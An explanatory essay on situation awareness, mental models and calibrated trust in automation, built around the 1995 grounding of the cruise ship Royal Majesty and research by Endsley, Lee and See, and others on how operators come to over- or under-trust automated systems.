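# Situation Awareness, Mental Models and Calibrated Trust in Automated Systems

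## Situation awareness, mental models and trust: the basic ideas

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next. Researchers first studied it mainly in pilots, and later in other people who supervise automation. Automation here means any system that does part of a task a person would otherwise do, from an autopilot to an AI agent. People rarely know everything about the automation they work with, so they act on a mental model and on trust. A mental model is their working knowledge of what the system does and when it fails, and trust is their attitude about whether the system will help them. Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. The grounding of a cruise ship in 1995 illustrates each of these ideas.

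### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, in clear weather and a calm sea. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was.

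Fifty-two minutes after the ship left port, the cable from its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver briefly recovered the satellite signal, then lost it for the rest of the voyage. It then switched, as its designers intended, to dead reckoning, advancing the last known position using the ship's compass heading and measured speed, with no correction for wind or current. A steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship off its track, and the error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour.

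The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch, and the letters SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) on a screen about three inches high. That screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The receiver also sent the position data to the autopilot and flagged them as invalid, but the autopilot came from another manufacturer, which had not programmed it to read the flags. The autopilot went on steering by the estimated positions, and the radar map on the console showed the ship on its planned track.

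Several clues suggested that the ship was off track. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare on the water kept him from identifying it by eye, and it was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer, who now had the watch, acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but he told the ship's master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The shallow-water alarm might have warned the officers up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at zero, the harbour setting.

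The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours. That figure fits the whole voyage from noon; counted from the first loss of signal, the time was about 33½ hours. The Board named the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, together with the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues.

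### Situation awareness and its three levels

The concept of situation awareness developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, largely in research on fighter pilots. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988, and Endsley and Jones (1997) explain it as three levels in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*. Level 1 is perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", which for a pilot include other aircraft, mountains and warning lights. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning" for the person's goals, as when a pilot recognises several separate aircraft as one known formation. A novice may perceive everything an expert does but understand much less of what it means. Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future", such as how that formation is likely to attack.

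On the *Royal Majesty*, awareness failed at all three levels. At Level 1, all the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters SOL and DR before the grounding, although they took the ship's position every hour from the small screen that displayed them. The NTSB called their monitoring deficient. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reconstructed the voyage from the crew's side and rejected that judgement. The letters were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, and the digits looked the same in either mode, so an officer who checked the screen expecting a position saw one. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that were available from data that a person could observe in practice, and they count expectation as part of the difference. Their argument bears on whether the officers were to blame, but there was still a Level 1 failure, because the information was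 on display for a day and a half and no officer took it in.

The second officer's failure with the red lights was at Level 2. He heard the lookouts' reports but did not work out what they meant. The lights stood on radio towers at the eastern end of Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes. Ships in the lanes generally cannot see them, so a ship that could was far too close to the island. At Level 3, nobody projected that a ship on this heading, with this wind, would reach the shoals. That failure followed from the others, because a ship that really had been in the lanes could have expected to dock in Boston the next morning.

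### What the officers believed about the system

A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how a system works, what it can do and when it fails. The officers' mental model of the GPS included one kind of failure. They had all seen episodes they called "chopping", in which interference or an obstructed antenna degraded the satellite signal. The receiver chirped, SOL and DR appeared, the radar map jumped about, and usually a loud position-fix alarm went off at the console. After a few minutes everything returned to normal. From these episodes, the officers had learned to expect GPS failures to be noisy and brief.

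The position-fix alarm could not detect the kind of failure that the broken cable caused. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position, and the alarm sounded if the GPS position differed from that estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The NTSB thought the officers were probably unaware of this limitation. They probably took the alarm's silence as a sign that the GPS was working properly.

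Accounts differ on how much the officers knew about dead-reckoning mode. The NTSB found that they lacked knowledge of it. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the whole bridge crew knew of the mode and how it worked, but had never imagined a sudden and total loss of signal. The officers' own testimony, that they understood the letters and had seen them before, supports Lützhöft and Dekker. But knowing that a mode exists is only part of a mental model. The officers did not know when the receiver might enter that mode and stay there, or how little they would notice if it did.

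Their training had given them little chance to learn this. None of them had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job instruction under routine conditions, and the cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's classroom and simulator courses.

A situation model is the current state of the mental model, or what a person believes the system and its surroundings are doing now. At 22:00 on 10 June, the second officer's situation model was that the GPS was fixing the ship's position by satellite and that the ship was in the northbound traffic lane. Both beliefs were false, but they were what his mental model would lead him to conclude from a steady map and an alarm that was not sounding.

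### Trust, reliance and capability

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the act of taking one. Lee and See object that these definitions confuse trust with intention and behaviour, which have different causes. They argue that beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort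 than it saves.

The officers plotted hourly positions on the chart from the GPS, so their reliance on it is documented. Their trust in it is harder to establish. The NTSB inferred from their testimony that they considered the GPS superior to the other position instruments. It suggested that after years of reliable service they may have seen no need for the traditional practice of checking two independent sources.

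Capability is how well a system actually performs under given conditions. The ship's GPS was accurate to within 100 metres while it received satellite signals. After it lost them, it kept showing digits of the same size, but its position was eventually wrong by 17 miles. Its capability fell within the first hour or so of the voyage, but the officers' trust did not change.

The usual names for the two ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where it is not good enough, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation where it is good enough, and a common cause is frequent false alarms. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, putting the benefits of the automation at risk.

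The crew of the *Royal Majesty* showed both misuse and something close to disuse. Steering by the GPS after its antenna cable separated was misuse. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which finds a ship's position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The second officer did not consult the Loran-C at all, because he regarded it as a backup for when the GPS failed. This comes close to disuse, but distrust does not explain it, since the NTSB found that he knew the Loran-C was accurate in those waters.

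### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this capability, and it may lead to misuse. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it and may lead to disuse. Lee and See also describe other properties of well-matched trust, such as how closely it follows differences in capability.

More trust is therefore the wrong goal for anyone who introduces a system. Suppose an automated aid is right 70 per cent of the time, but one user expects it to be right 50 per cent of the time and another expects 90 per cent. If a persuasive introduction raises both expectations by ten percentage points, the first user's error shrinks from 20 points to 10, while the second user's grows from 20 to 30. Average trust rises, but the average error is still 20 points. The introduction makes the first user more likely to accept good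 advice, but it also makes the second more likely to accept bad advice.

Trusting the GPS less at all times would have been no better. It had worked well on the *Royal Majesty* for about three years, and near Bermuda it was a better guide than the Loran-C, which is less accurate there. Officers who always doubted it would have given up their best instrument for most of the route. They needed to trust it less when it lost the satellite signal, and to do that they had to know that the signal could be lost without an obvious warning and where to look for the signs.

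It is less certain whether such knowledge would have saved the ship. The console did not show the receiver's mode, and the installer had left the receiver's external alarm unconnected. The NTSB held that a proper alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left port, whatever they believed about the GPS. Lützhöft and Dekker doubt that even an officer who had noticed the letters DR would immediately have concluded that the ship was no longer heading for Boston. The case is good evidence that a wrong mental model can keep trust too high, but much weaker evidence that a correct one would have lowered it, since nobody corrected these officers' beliefs and observed the effect on their trust. Researchers have to test that separately, by teaching people how a system works and fails, then checking whether their trust comes to match its performance or only rises.

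## How a mental model produces situation awareness, and how a wrong one distorts it

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* expected a GPS failure to be noisy and brief, so when the bridge was quiet, they concluded that the GPS was working. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) gives a general account of how people use lasting knowledge like this to understand their current situation, and how that process goes wrong. Endsley treats two limits on human thinking as critical obstacles to situation awareness. People can attend to only a few things at once, and working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has very little room. Endsley proposes that people get around these limits by pursuing goals and using mental models.

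### From a goal to an action

The process usually begins with a goal. People who operate complex systems have several goals, and the one they are pursuing determines which mental model they use. A pilot trying to save fuel thinks about the aircraft in terms of altitude, wind and engine settings. The same pilot trying to get round a thunderstorm draws on knowledge of weather and of what the aircraft can withstand.

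A mental model tells a pilot which features of a system matter, and therefore where to look and what to listen for (Level 1, perception). The model also includes how these features relate, which lets the pilot work out what the separate readings together mean for the goal (Level 2). The pilot then runs the model forward to predict what will happen next (Level 3). For example, a pilot who knows how storms develop and how fast the aircraft is approaching one can estimate whether a gap in the clouds will still be open in ten minutes.

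In Endsley's account, experts remember typical situations as well as general facts about systems, and they recognise a new situation by matching a few critical cues to a type they know. If the match is good, they can comprehend the situation and project its course almost at once, because they already know what that type means and how it tends to develop. A course of action may also come to mind, in which case they hardly have to deliberate.

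The terms schema, mental model and script come from cognitive psychology. A schema is an organised body of knowledge in long-term memory about a kind of thing or event, with slots for the details of each case. A mental model, in this theory, is a complex schema for how a system behaves. A script is a schema for a sequence of actions, such as the drill a crew follows for an engine fire.

A fighter pilot who recognises several aircraft as one formation shows Level 2 awareness, and the same example illustrates the whole sequence. The pilot's goal is to survive an encounter with the enemy, and the mental model for that goal covers enemy aircraft and tactics. The pilot uses this model to search for other aircraft, pick out several, and identify them as hostile from a few features (Level 1). Their spacing and relative positions match a formation the pilot has learned, so the pilot sees them as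 one group with a purpose (Level 2). The pilot knows how such a formation usually attacks and where it is relative to the pilot's own aircraft, and so anticipates the likely attacks (Level 3). The pilot then begins the evasive manoeuvre learned in training for this situation.

The sequence can also start from the environment. A warning light or an unfamiliar noise unrelated to the current goal may draw the pilot's attention, and the pilot's interpretation of it may call for a new goal and a different mental model. For example, a pilot who is trying to save fuel has to change goals if an engine catches fire. Endsley holds that good situation awareness depends on alternating between the two directions, using goals to decide what to look for while staying open to signs that the goal should change. People miss those signs if they attend only to their current goal, but they never build up a coherent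 picture if they respond to every new signal.

### How a model saves effort and fills gaps

Comparing an expert with a novice shows how a mental model saves attention and memory. Suppose four aircraft appear, each with a position, heading, altitude and speed. A novice who treats these as separate facts must remember sixteen values and work out how they relate while they keep changing. An expert who recognises the formation needs to remember little more than its type, position and heading, because much of the rest is already in long-term memory. The expert also has a good idea of which values to recheck first, and so wastes less attention.

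A schema can supply information that a person has not perceived. If a pilot knows the type of an approaching aircraft but has no reading of its speed, the pilot can use the usual speed for that type as an estimate, called a default value. Defaults let experienced people understand a situation and predict its course from incomplete data, which is often all they have. They can also cause errors, because a default is only what is normally true. A person may later forget that the figure was an assumption and give it as much weight as one they read from an instrument.

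### The mental model and the situation model

Defaults are a reason to distinguish what a person knows about a kind of system from what they believe about this particular one now. Endsley later illustrated this distinction with a car engine. A driver's mental model of an engine is general knowledge, such as what the parts do, that an engine needs coolant, and that a hot one may fail. The situation model is what the driver believes about the engine's current state, including its speed, temperature and remaining fuel, and what these values mean. A driver who sees the temperature needle climbing and concludes that the engine will overheat before the next town has a situation model that includes all three levels of awareness.

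The mental model changes slowly, through training and experience, while the situation model changes from minute to minute. Either can be wrong while the other is right, at least for a time. A driver who understands engines well will have a false situation model if the temperature gauge is stuck. A driver who mistakes the temperature gauge for an oil pressure gauge may still be right that the engine is running normally, because it usually is.

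This second kind of case matters to anyone testing whether users understand a system. While the system works normally, a user with a poor mental model and a user with a good one may believe the same things about what it is doing. Their beliefs differ in unusual conditions, when the user with the poor model has little time to learn. On the *Royal Majesty*, the belief that the GPS was fixing the ship's position by satellite had been true on almost every day of the previous three years.

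The remedies also differ. The driver with the stuck gauge needs a working one, and a lesson about engines would not help. The driver who has mistaken the gauge for another will keep misreading it, however accurate it is, until they learn which gauge it is.

### What a wrong model does at each level

Suppose the fighter pilot's knowledge of enemy tactics is out of date. Under the old tactics, attackers always came from ahead, so the pilot searches mainly ahead and misses two aircraft low on one side (Level 1). When the leading aircraft turn away as a lure, the pilot mistakes the turn for a retreat (Level 2). The pilot expects the distance between them to grow and concludes that it is safe to follow (Level 3). The script for a retreating enemy is pursuit, and the pilot carries it out quickly and competently.

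A mental model is valuable because it lets the pilot act quickly, but once the tactics have changed, that speed is a disadvantage because it leaves no time for doubt. The pilot also searches where the old tactics suggest, and so is least likely to see the aircraft that would reveal the change.

Expectations can alter what people perceive even when they look or listen in the right place. A pilot who expects a clearance to 10,000 feet may hear "10,000" when the controller says "11,000". The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* probably made this kind of mistake when he took a radar target for the buoy he was expecting.

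The taxonomy of errors in Endsley's paper separates three faults at Level 2, where a person has the data and must interpret them. The first is having a poor model or none at all. A pilot who has never learned that the autopilot can descend in a mode that ignores the selected altitude will watch the aircraft pass that altitude without knowing why. The second is knowing the right model but using another, as when a pilot who has just changed aircraft types reads the new displays by the rules of the old ones. The third is over-reliance on defaults, as when a pilot understands every mode but assumes that the autopilot is in its usual one and does not check. These faults call for different remedies. Teaching would help the first pilot, but the other two already have the knowledge and need something at the time to make them apply it.

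### How often these errors occur

In 1996 the human factors researcher Debra Jones and Endsley used this taxonomy to classify errors in reports that pilots and air traffic controllers had sent to NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. About 7 per cent of the situation-awareness errors came from a poor or missing mental model, 6.5 per cent from using the wrong model, and 4.6 per cent from relying too much on default values, about 18 per cent in total. Roughly three-quarters of all the errors were at Level 1, most commonly failures to monitor or observe available information.

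These figures may well understate the role of faulty mental models, which they show as a minor cause of trouble. The taxonomy classifies an error by the level at which it occurs, but according to the theory, people use their mental models to decide where to look. Some pilots who failed to check an instrument may have done so because they believed it would show nothing useful. A short written report can establish that a pilot did not look at something, but seldom why. Pilots also could not report errors they never discovered, and they had nothing to report to NASA when a false belief happened to cause no trouble.

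The researchers also could not examine anyone's mental model. They inferred it from accounts that people wrote after learning how the incident ended, and another reader might have classified some of the cases differently. The count shows that such errors occur regularly in ordinary flying, but it doesn't establish what share of all errors starts with a wrong model.

### Whether people notice that they are wrong

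*Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control* (Jones, 1997) tested something close to the assumption that experience will eventually contradict users' false beliefs about a new system and lead them to change their minds. The study concerned representational errors, in which people perceive the relevant information correctly but misinterpret it because of what they already believe.

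Jones put air traffic controllers in a realistic simulation of their work, gave them a piece of false information, and then supplied cues that pointed to the error. The cues differed in how they related to the controller's schema. An invented example may help here. Suppose a controller wrongly believes that a certain flight is a small propeller aircraft, when it is a jet:

- A bizarre cue is flatly at odds with the schema, such as a speed that no propeller aircraft could reach.
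- An irrelevant cue hints at the truth, but the schema gives the controller no reason to think about it. The flight's call sign might belong to an airline that flies only jets.
- An unexpected cue is an event that the controller would not have predicted, such as a request for a very high cruising altitude.
- The absence of an expected cue is an event that should have happened and did not. The aircraft never falls behind the jets around it, for instance.

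As Jones had predicted, bizarre cues had more effect on the controllers' situation awareness than irrelevant ones. Jones had also predicted that unexpected events would have more effect than the absence of expected ones, but there was no difference between them. The experiment is therefore not evidence that silence is a better or worse warning than a signal. *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments* (Jones and Endsley, 2000) reported the same hypotheses and the same pattern of results. The two publications appear to describe one experiment, in which case the later article is not a replication.

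These results are a reason not to rely on users to correct themselves. Controllers' job is to notice when aircraft do not behave as planned, yet Jones concluded that such errors are difficult to prevent even when cues are supplied to expose them. Adding more cues may not solve the problem. Suppose each cue had an even chance of exposing a false belief, independently of the others. Half of the people who held the belief would still hold it after one cue, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. In practice more of them would probably keep it, because cues are rarely independent. A person who has explained away one oddity has an explanation ready for the next. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* kept his belief about the ship's position even after he failed to see a buoy he expected and heard reports of lights he did not expect.

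In the experiment, bizarre cues worked better than irrelevant ones. A designer who can choose how a system reveals a fault should therefore choose a cue that would make no sense if all were well, rather than a small change in a display that otherwise looks normal. Jones and Endsley similarly conclude that designers should emphasise the kinds of information that operators are naturally less inclined to respond to.

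Jones gave controllers false information about the current situation, which gave them a false situation model but did not change their general understanding of air traffic. A user with a wrong mental model of an automated system has a harder task, because they must notice that something is wrong and then work out from this one surprise what they had misunderstood about the system in general. A driver whose lane-keeping system fails on a bend may conclude that it cannot handle sharp bends, that it could not detect worn road markings, or that the failure was a one-off. Only some of these conclusions would help on the next road. The experiment did not measure whether people can work out what they had misunderstood, and it gives no reason to expect them to manage it unaided.

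### The objection that situation awareness is a folk model

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that their field is prone to folk models, everyday explanations that pass for scientific ones because the words are familiar. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. They argued that researchers who use such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into specific things they can measure. They also argued that no evidence could prove these models false, and that people readily extend them to situations they were never meant to describe.

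The charges apply to situation awareness. Saying that the second officer did not act on the red lights because he had lost situation awareness is circular if the only evidence of the loss is that he did not act on them. The same explanation could be given for anything he overlooked, and it would be just as circular. Mental models are open to the same complaint. An investigator who infers a wrong mental model from an operator's reliance on a machine, and then cites that model as the cause of the reliance, has not explained the reliance.

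Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which they saw as under attack. They pointed to a large body of experiments on each, and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and self-ratings, with help from computational models. They also insisted that these constructs are distinct from performance. A crew may perform perfectly on an uneventful flight while knowing very little about what the autopilot is doing, and a crew that understands an emergency exactly may still be unable to prevent a crash.

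Measuring situation awareness separately from performance avoids this circular reasoning. If a researcher stops a simulation, asks pilots where the other aircraft are and checks the answers against the simulator's records, the score does not depend on whether the pilots later make a mistake. The researcher can then predict that pilots with low scores will cope worse with a surprise, and that prediction could turn out to be false. In the work on air traffic controllers, a hypothesis about schemata did turn out to be false. This did little damage to the theory, because the hypothesis concerned which of two kinds of cue would have more effect, and Endsley's account of how people use mental models is compatible with either answer.

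The reply answers the claim that no evidence could ever count against statements about situation awareness, but it does not justify every use of the term. After an accident there is usually no independent measurement of what the operators knew, so investigators have to work backwards from the outcome, and circular reasoning is then hardest to avoid. Dekker also objects on moral grounds that investigators and courts have come to accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as if it were negligence. To say that someone lacked awareness, one must compare what they knew with what was true and relevant. A researcher running a simulator study decides in advance what is relevant, whereas accident investigators decide it when they already know the outcome.

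Endsley answered a wider group of critics in 2015, arguing that they had misunderstood her model. Some had read the three levels as a fixed sequence in which people collect data, then interpret them, then predict. She replied that people also use their understanding to decide which data to seek, and that default values let them understand a situation before they have perceived all of it. Others had called the model static. She pointed out that it contains a feedback loop, in which people act on their surroundings and then take in the results.

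This answer shows that critics who refute a strict one-way sequence are not refuting Endsley's theory, but it is less helpful for judging whether the theory is true. A model in which goals can direct perception and perception can change goals is compatible with more kinds of behaviour than a one-way sequence, so it is harder to test as a whole. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether a particular false belief makes people miss a particular cue.

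The disagreement continues. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorsed the concept's usefulness and agreed with Endsley about the critics' errors, but he had also co-written the 2008 reply. *State-of-Science*, a review of research on situation awareness in individuals, teams and systems, notes that the term still has no universally accepted definition and that the topic is unusually contentious.

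Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, traces the disagreement to two views of the mind. In the first, mind and world are separate systems, and the researcher's job is to describe structures inside the mind. In the second, they form a single system, and the mind is a means of adapting to the demands of a situation. In the case of the *Royal Majesty*, someone who holds the first view will ask what the officers believed, while someone who holds the second will ask what they had to work with on the bridge, as Lützhöft and Dekker did when they compared the size of the mode letters with that of the position digits.

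Someone introducing a system can ask both questions without settling the philosophical debate, but should not ignore the critics' point about circularity. Relying too much on a system does not by itself show that users misunderstand it, because they may understand it well and be short of time. Blaming a wrong mental model requires separate evidence of what the users believed, preferably from before anything went wrong.

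## Why calibrating trust requires correcting the mental model, and where the argument stops

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted the GPS too much and misunderstood how it could fail. A common view in human factors research is that such misunderstandings cause poorly calibrated trust, and that users' mental models must therefore be corrected before they can trust a system appropriately. Whether this view is right depends on what it means for trust to match a system and how people come to trust one.

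### What it means for trust to match a system

Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other properties of well-matched trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust match differences in capability. Suppose a translation program gets 95 per cent of sentences right in French and 50 per cent in Thai, while a user expects 80 per cent in French and 75 per cent in Thai. The user knows the program is better at French, but resolution is poor because the user's trust differs by only 5 points between the two languages, while the program's capability differs by 45.

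Trust has high functional specificity if it differs between the parts or modes of a system, and high temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The officers' trust in the GPS had low temporal specificity, because it did not fall when the GPS lost the satellite signal. But people's trust can be functionally specific. Lee and See cite experiments with simulated industrial plants in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently.

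### How people come to trust a system

In 1987 Bonnie Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in machines, adapted a theory of how trust grows between people. In her account, trust starts when the user learns to predict the system by watching it. The user then comes to see it as dependable, and finally has faith that it will cope with new situations. Trust therefore depends on a mental model, because the user needs one to predict what the system will do.

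A later experiment by Muir and Neville Moray found the opposite order, with faith important at the start and predictability last. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it work, so they could trust it on that basis. Lee and See therefore replace the stages with three kinds of information that people can acquire in any order. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for.

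People turn this information into trust in three ways. Analytic reasoning works from what they know about the system to how it will probably behave, which takes the most effort and draws most directly on a mental model. Analogical reasoning judges the system by its category or reputation, or by a rule such as trusting certified equipment. The third way is affective, a feeling of ease or unease as the system meets or violates their expectations. Lee and See hold that trust is ultimately a feeling, and that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse.

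Only the analytic route clearly depends on understanding the system. In one alarm experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect by making people's beliefs less accurate.

Their evidence for the affective route comes partly from a gambling task. Healthy participants began to avoid the risky choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex kept making those choices, although their reasoning was intact. This is evidence that feelings can guide risky decisions before reasoning does, but the participants were choosing between gambles, not deciding whether to rely on a machine.

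### The argument from the mental model to trust

The argument for correcting mental models has four steps:

1. Users cannot see a system's capability directly. They can see what it did last time, but not how likely it is to be right next time.
2. They therefore infer its capability from cues, such as past results, a warning light or the weather.
3. Their mental model tells them which cues matter and what each one means.
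4. If the model is wrong, they will misread or ignore some cues, and their trust will be wrong when conditions change what the system can do.

The last step includes a condition because a wrong mental model may do no harm while circumstances stay the same. Suppose a car keeps its lane by using a camera to follow the painted lines. The camera loses the lines when the sun is low. Some of these cars have a dashboard icon that is green when the camera can follow the lines and grey when it cannot. One driver knows how the car steers, while another thinks it follows a stored map. While the sun is high, both trust the car equally, and both are right to. The table shows what happens when the sun gets low, in cars with and without the icon.

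| | The car has the icon | The car has no icon |
|---|---|---|
| **Right model:** the car follows painted lines | The driver sees the icon turn grey, knows that the car can no longer steer, and takes over. | The driver is wary because of the low sun, but cannot tell exactly when the camera loses the lines. |
| **Wrong model:** the car follows a stored map | The driver sees the icon turn grey, assumes that the map is updating, and leaves the car to steer. | The driver sees nothing that seems relevant and trusts the car until it drifts. |

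A correct mental model helps a driver even without the icon, whereas the icon is useful only to a driver who knows what it means. Endsley makes a related distinction between confidence in a system generally and confidence in it now. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), she lists what an operator must know to have confidence in the system now: whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the limits of its programming, and whether its actions will meet the operator's goals. Operators need current information to answer these questions, and a mental model to know what counts as good data or where the limits are.

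The third step of the argument has a gap, because a designer can build the meaning into the cue. If the dashboard displayed "Take the wheel" instead of a grey icon, the driver who believes in the map would probably take the wheel too. The NTSB reasoned this way about the unconnected alarm on the *Royal Majesty*. But a warning is also automated and has limits, and the ship's position-fix alarm could not detect the failure that mattered. With clear warnings, users need to know less about a system, but they still need to know which failures the warnings cover.

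### What users can learn from results alone

Users might also do without a model by counting how often the system succeeds. Suppose a program that reads handwritten forms is right on 95 per cent of clear forms and 50 per cent of faded ones, and four forms in five are clear. Its overall success rate is 86 per cent. A clerk who checks its output for long enough can learn that figure without knowing how the program works.

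The clerk's trust is then correct on average, but 9 points too low for every clear form and 36 points too high for every faded one. If half of the next batch is faded, the program's success rate will fall to 72.5 per cent, and the clerk's estimate will be wrong even on average.

The clerk could correct this by keeping separate counts for clear and faded forms, without learning how the program works. The clerk would need many results of each kind, prompt feedback on which were wrong, and the idea of sorting the forms by fading rather than, say, length. Users cannot learn this way when failures are rare or disastrous. The ship's officers had three years of results from the GPS, but apparently none included a long, quiet loss of signal.

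A clerk who has learned that the program fails on faded forms already has a mental model in the broad sense, because knowing when a system fails is part of one. But if any expectation about a system counts as a mental model, the claim that trust depends on one is true by definition and gives no guidance on what to teach. The claim is useful only if it specifies which knowledge users need.

### Knowing when a system fails and knowing how it works

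Appropriate trust cannot require complete knowledge of how a system works. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for a complete understanding to be practical. If appropriate trust required that understanding, nobody could have it in the systems where trust matters most.

Some of the research they review suggests that it can be enough for users to know when a system is reliable. Air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was not completely reliable calibrated their trust better and divided their attention suitably between the predictions and the raw data. In both cases, people could learn how far to trust the output without knowing the algorithm.

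A 2018 field study of British rail signallers had more complicated results. Researchers observed 21 experienced signallers in four control centres as they supervised Automatic Route Setting, a program that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains get priority. The program does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate it and step in when they disagree. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, then asked how much the signaller agreed with 19 statements about the program.

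The signallers all agreed that the program performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption, so their trust seems to have depended on the conditions. Of the three statements about understanding the program, they agreed least with the one about knowing why it made its decisions. They apparently had a clearer idea of when it performed badly than of the reasons for its decisions.

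Yet the signallers who felt they understood the program better did tend to leave more to it. The share of time signallers spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent. The researchers compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most, judging each against others at the same workstation. Those who intervened least agreed more that they understood how the program worked and why it made its decisions, and they also trusted it more. The two groups did not differ on the statements about its competence, which laboratory studies had found to be among the strongest influences on trust. This may be because all the signallers used the same program, so its performance varied much less than in experiments where researchers deliberately change it.

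These comparisons are weak evidence. Nine of the 57 possible comparisons (19 statements for each of three kinds of activity) reached the usual significance threshold, and about three would be expected to do so by chance. Nobody tested whether the signallers who said they understood the program did understand it. Nobody judged whether the interventions were necessary either, so the signallers who left more to the program may have been better calibrated or merely more trusting.

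On this evidence, users most need to know the conditions in which a system fails and how to recognise them. Knowing how the system works is useful when it helps them predict failures they have not met. For example, a driver who has learned only that lane-keeping fails in low sun has no reason to expect trouble on a newly resurfaced road with no markings. Knowing that the camera follows painted lines would be enough to predict that failure, without any further knowledge of the software.

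Designers can also make the system itself easier to predict. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can judge when to trust it, though they present this as a question for research.

### Why a correct model may not be enough

Even a user who knows exactly when a system fails may still trust it too much or too little, because feelings can persist despite that knowledge. Lee and See quote an operator whose plant had moved him from the boiler to a computerised control room. He was used to judging the boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and after the move he said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". He could learn that the new instruments are accurate and still feel uneasy about relying on them.

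Users also compare the system with themselves. In a 1993 experiment, the automation's performance was based on each participant's own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. If they misjudged their own ability, teaching them about the automation would not have removed this bias. Someone with a heavy workload may also accept a recommendation they rightly doubt because they have no time to check it.

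Convenience alone may lead people to rely on a system whether or not they trust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of answers to electrical engineering questions, one written by a person and one by AI. Some answers contained deliberate errors. The researchers first hid the sources, then labelled them correctly in one round and swapped the labels in another.

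The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. They said they distrusted AI but used it often because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when stuck at two in the morning. The students thus relied more on the source they trusted less. If students use AI for convenience, teaching them more about its errors may not make them use it less.

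The study is small, and the researchers interviewed students about their reliance instead of observing it over time. It also treats reliance mainly as how often students turn to a source, not how often they accept a wrong answer. A student who uses AI every night but checks each answer may be relying on it appropriately. One participant mentioned being able to check answers privately, but also admitted to using AI more than was probably sensible.

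### How high trust can hide the evidence against it

Experience may not correct what users have misunderstood about a system, because of a feedback loop that Lee and See describe. An operator who trusts a system tends to monitor it less, and so knows less about what it is doing and misses some of its faults. Noticing those faults would have corrected the operator's mental model. Without that correction, trust stays high or keeps growing.

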